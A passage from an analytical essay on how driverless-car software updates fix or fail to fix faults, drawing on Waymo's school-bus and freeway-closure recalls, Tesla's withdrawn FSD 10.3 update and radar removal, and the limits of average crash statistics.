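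This approach suits software that changes often, because developers could soon train for a fixed test as they can for any stored scene. But it requires regulators to judge an argument instead of checking a score. Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo's safety case, for example, supports the company's process for approving releases: if Waymo applies the process rigorously, each new version should be acceptably safe. The team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who run the tests, which reduces the risk that people will defend their own work. The argument still depends on the process catching harmful regressions before release.

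In the US, no federal agency approves a software update before a company installs it. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall once it has evidence of a safety defect, which often comes only after cars have failed on the road.

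## What recalls and withdrawn updates show about fixes on the road

When a company recalls driving software in the US, it files a report with NHTSA that describes the defect, the events behind the recall and the remedy. These reports are the best public evidence of how fixes perform after release. Some fixes worked, some solved only part of the problem, and some updates caused new faults.

Waymo's fix for collisions with gates and chains seems to have worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles with software older than the release of 7 November 2024. Waymo filed the report in May 2025, six months after that release. NHTSA closed its investigation into the collisions in July 2025, and none of Waymo's recalls since then has concerned gates or chains. Waymo also hasn't issued a second recall for towed vehicles or utility poles, the subjects of its 2024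 recalls. The lack of repeat recalls is only weak evidence that developers can collect failures and correct them, because a minor collision doesn't always lead to a recall.

### School buses

In Texas, drivers in both directions have to stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights or a stop sign, unless the bus is on the other side of a divided highway. Georgia has a similar law. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025) after a media report from Atlanta. A driverless Waymo car had stopped for a school bus, then driven around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

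Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo had not changed the feature, which had not caused this behaviour before the release.

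The fault was therefore a regression, in which a change to prediction disrupted a rule that depended on it, much as Google's engineers had warned in 2015. This is evidence against the hope that separating a system into components will keep a change in one from affecting the others. More training pictures of school buses would not have helped, because these cars had already slowed or stopped for the bus.

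The table combines Waymo's filing with the Austin school district's account, as reported by Community Impact.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later links to the release |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5 November | Waymo starts to install the fix and assures the district that it has dealt with the problem |
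| 17 November | All affected cars have the fix |
| 20 November | The district reports 19 violations, five of them since Waymo's assurance, and asks Waymo to stop driving at the start and end of the school day |
| 1 December | Waymo receives its 20th Austin citation of the school year |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo refused to stop driving during those hours. The five violations after its assurance are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some of the cars may still have been waiting for the update. The citation on 1 December came after every car had the update, but one violation is little evidence of whether the rate had changed. The district had recorded an average of 1.5 violations a week, so even cars without the update might have committed only one or two in the two weeks after 20 November, which included Thanksgiving.

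The fix may also have addressed only part of the problem. Waymo linked 12 citations to the August release, while the Austin district alone counted 19 violations by 20 November. The company and the district may have counted differently, but some of the other violations could have had another cause.

In Austin on 12 January 2026, a self-driving car passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), says the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had done what supporters of a safe fallback recommend, but it would have been safer to keep waiting.

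Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo claims that its November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but that may be a low standard. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often people pass school buses illegally, but the filing does not give the rates.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The total number of these identified incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

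Without the total and the dates, we can't tell from that majority whether the rate of incidents rose or fell. For example, if 12 incidents had happened in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 13 in the next 13 school weeks, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by a quarter.

Waymo's November fix may have cured the fault from August, but its cars kept passing school buses. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If that holds, its later improvements may have worked, which would support the view that repeated correction eventually removes such faults. It would also mean that children remained exposed to the problem for several months after the first fix.

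### Closed freeways

The school-bus recall covers software from an 11-week period, which points to a particular release. Waymo's June 2026 recall over freeway construction zones covers systems produced from March 2022 to May 2026. That suggests a long-standing weakness, though Waymo could have chosen the dates to include every car capable of driverless freeway travel.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after its cars drove into work zones at least 13 times. On 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to help the cars better identify closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again before the recall.

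Waymo's remedy addressed both causes it had suggested, poor recognition and misplaced priorities, according to the amended filing that NHTSA published in July. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote workers more ways to help. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, nine days after it began installing the update.

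Waymo cars kept entering closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

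Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department acted because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones despite the company's corrective actions. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a recall covering its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo has no final fix, so for now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

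The entry on Route 101 posed the same danger to road workers behind the cones as the entries in May, but the software may not have failed for the same reason. The November recall covers closed lanes in general and includes Waymo's sixth-generation system, while the June recall covered only construction zones and the fifth generation. In June, Waymo named recognition and priorities as possible causes. Its November statement, quoted in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), describes what the cars did but doesn't explain why.

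The earliest incident in the November count came more than three months after freeway driving resumed. If there were no earlier ones, the June fix may have worked until a later release undid it, or the cars may have met kinds of closure in the autumn that the fix had never covered. Waymo could check which by running the June software on recordings of the autumn incidents. If that software stays out of the closed lanes, a later update probably caused a regression, but if it drives in, the fix was incomplete.

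Either way, the case supports the critics who doubt that repairing one failure after another is enough. Waymo's cars still entered closed lanes despite two rounds of restrictions and a software remedy aimed at this behaviour. The case gives less support to calls for more kinds of sensor, because these cars already had cameras, lidar and radar. Supporters of a safe fallback can point out that keeping the cars off freeways prevents the failure, though it also means giving up the freeway service.

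Such limits work less well when the boundary is harder to define. In its May 2026 recall over flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA. Its cars still got stuck on flooded streets that November.

Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerns police hand signals. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, but a few weeks is too little time to show whether the fix will last. As in Uber's Tempe crash, the car needed to keep using what it had seen a moment earlier. Better recognition of hand signals would not help while the officer is hidden.

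### Tesla's withdrawn update and the removal of radar

Version 10.3 of Tesla's FSD software shows how an update can cause a new fault without making a network less accurate. In October 2021, while Tesla was testing FSD with selected owners, Musk wrote that the company's testers had found a regression in some left turns at traffic lights and that Tesla was working on a fix. Tesla released the update on 23 October, and within hours owners reported false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla stopped the rollout, switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking on affected cars, and began returning them to the previous version.

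Tesla then recalled 11,704 cars. It traced the false braking to a loss of communication between two chips in the car's computer, which could occur after the car had been in a low-power state. The networks that process video then ran less regularly and could produce negative speeds for other vehicles, as if they were moving backwards. The emergency braking system reacted to these false readings. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the fault, and by 29 October almost all the cars had corrected software.

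Testing the networks on stored images might well have missed this fault, because it appeared only when they ran on the car's own computer in certain conditions. The case supports Koopman's warning that any update, with or without retraining, can invalidate earlier experience. Because Tesla released the update in stages, the fault reached only a small part of its fleet. But owners found it on public roads after Tesla's internal tests had failed to, and Tesla had to switch off one safeguard while it fixed the problem.

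The effect of removing radar is much less certain. Tesla began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars without radar in North America in May 2021. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 of these two models, after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. By May it had 758. Drivers typically described sudden braking on a highway, with driver assistance on and nothing in the way.

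The Washington Post counted 107 complaints of false braking over about three months to early 2022, compared with 34 over the previous 22 months. The rise began about half a year after the first Teslas without radar appeared and soon after the trouble with version 10.3. Tesla had also sold many more cars and changed its software several times, and news coverage may have prompted more owners to complain. Teslas with radar had also braked for no reason, sometimes near bridges.

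NHTSA did not name a cause when it opened the investigation, and the cause can't be determined from complaint counts alone. If removing radar caused the false braking, the case would support the view that safety needs independent sensors. If the new camera networks were simply immature, more training could have solved the problem, as Tesla expected. To distinguish between these explanations, Tesla would have to compare false braking in cars with radar and cars without it, using otherwise similar software on similar roads.

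### How the average can improve while a failure persists

Waymo's overall crash record looks far better than its recalls might suggest. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The figure comes from

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's injury crashes per mile / human drivers' injury crashes per mile)

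Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA, and counts every crash with a reported injury, whoever was at fault. It estimates the rate for human drivers from police crash records and mileage in the areas where it operates, and adjusts for differences in where its cars drive. In its published comparisons, Waymo has also raised the human rate to allow for injury crashes missing from police records, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes.

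That last adjustment favours Waymo but can't explain most of the gap. If the 82% figure includes it, the reduction would still be about 74% without it.

Another objection is that Waymo carried out the analysis itself. The human rate also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic emergency braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Koopman has long argued that a low rate of injury crashes does not show that the rate of deaths is also low. At the average US rate, 270 million miles would produce only about three deaths, too few for a firm comparison.

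Waymo's crash record is still strong evidence that its approach can produce a safe car, because its fleet has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But Waymo combines retraining with several kinds of sensor, detailed maps and remote workers, and the record doesn't show which of these is responsible for the difference.

The average is also a poor way to detect a release that makes the cars less safe. Suppose human drivers would have had 4 injury crashes per million miles, or 1,080 over 270 million miles, and Waymo's cars had about 194. The release that caused the school-bus fault was in wide use for about nine weeks. At two million miles a week, the cars would have driven 18 million miles in that time and, at their average rate, had about 13 injury crashes. If the release had doubled that number to 26, the overall reduction would have dropped only from 82% to 81%.

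Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, so the fault added nothing to the injury count. Each illegal pass still put children at risk, but even a fatal one would barely change the average. The freeway entries in October and November caused no reported injuries and came after the period that the 82% figure covers. The crash record and the recalls are compatible because Waymo's cars can avoid most of the common crashes that people cause and still repeat a rare mistake that most people would not make.

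Outsiders can't work out how often fixes fail, because neither Waymo nor Tesla publishes which scenarios each release newly passes or fails. The public doesn't see regressions that a company catches before release, or most fixes that work, so recalls make the process look worse than it is. Unreported failures make it look better than it is. Austin's school buses have cameras that record passing cars, but few construction zones have anything similar.

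The public record also doesn't include how often the cars faced each situation. Twenty illegal passes would be a failure rate of 4% if Waymo's cars had met 500 stopped school buses in Austin, and 0.04% if they had met 50,000.
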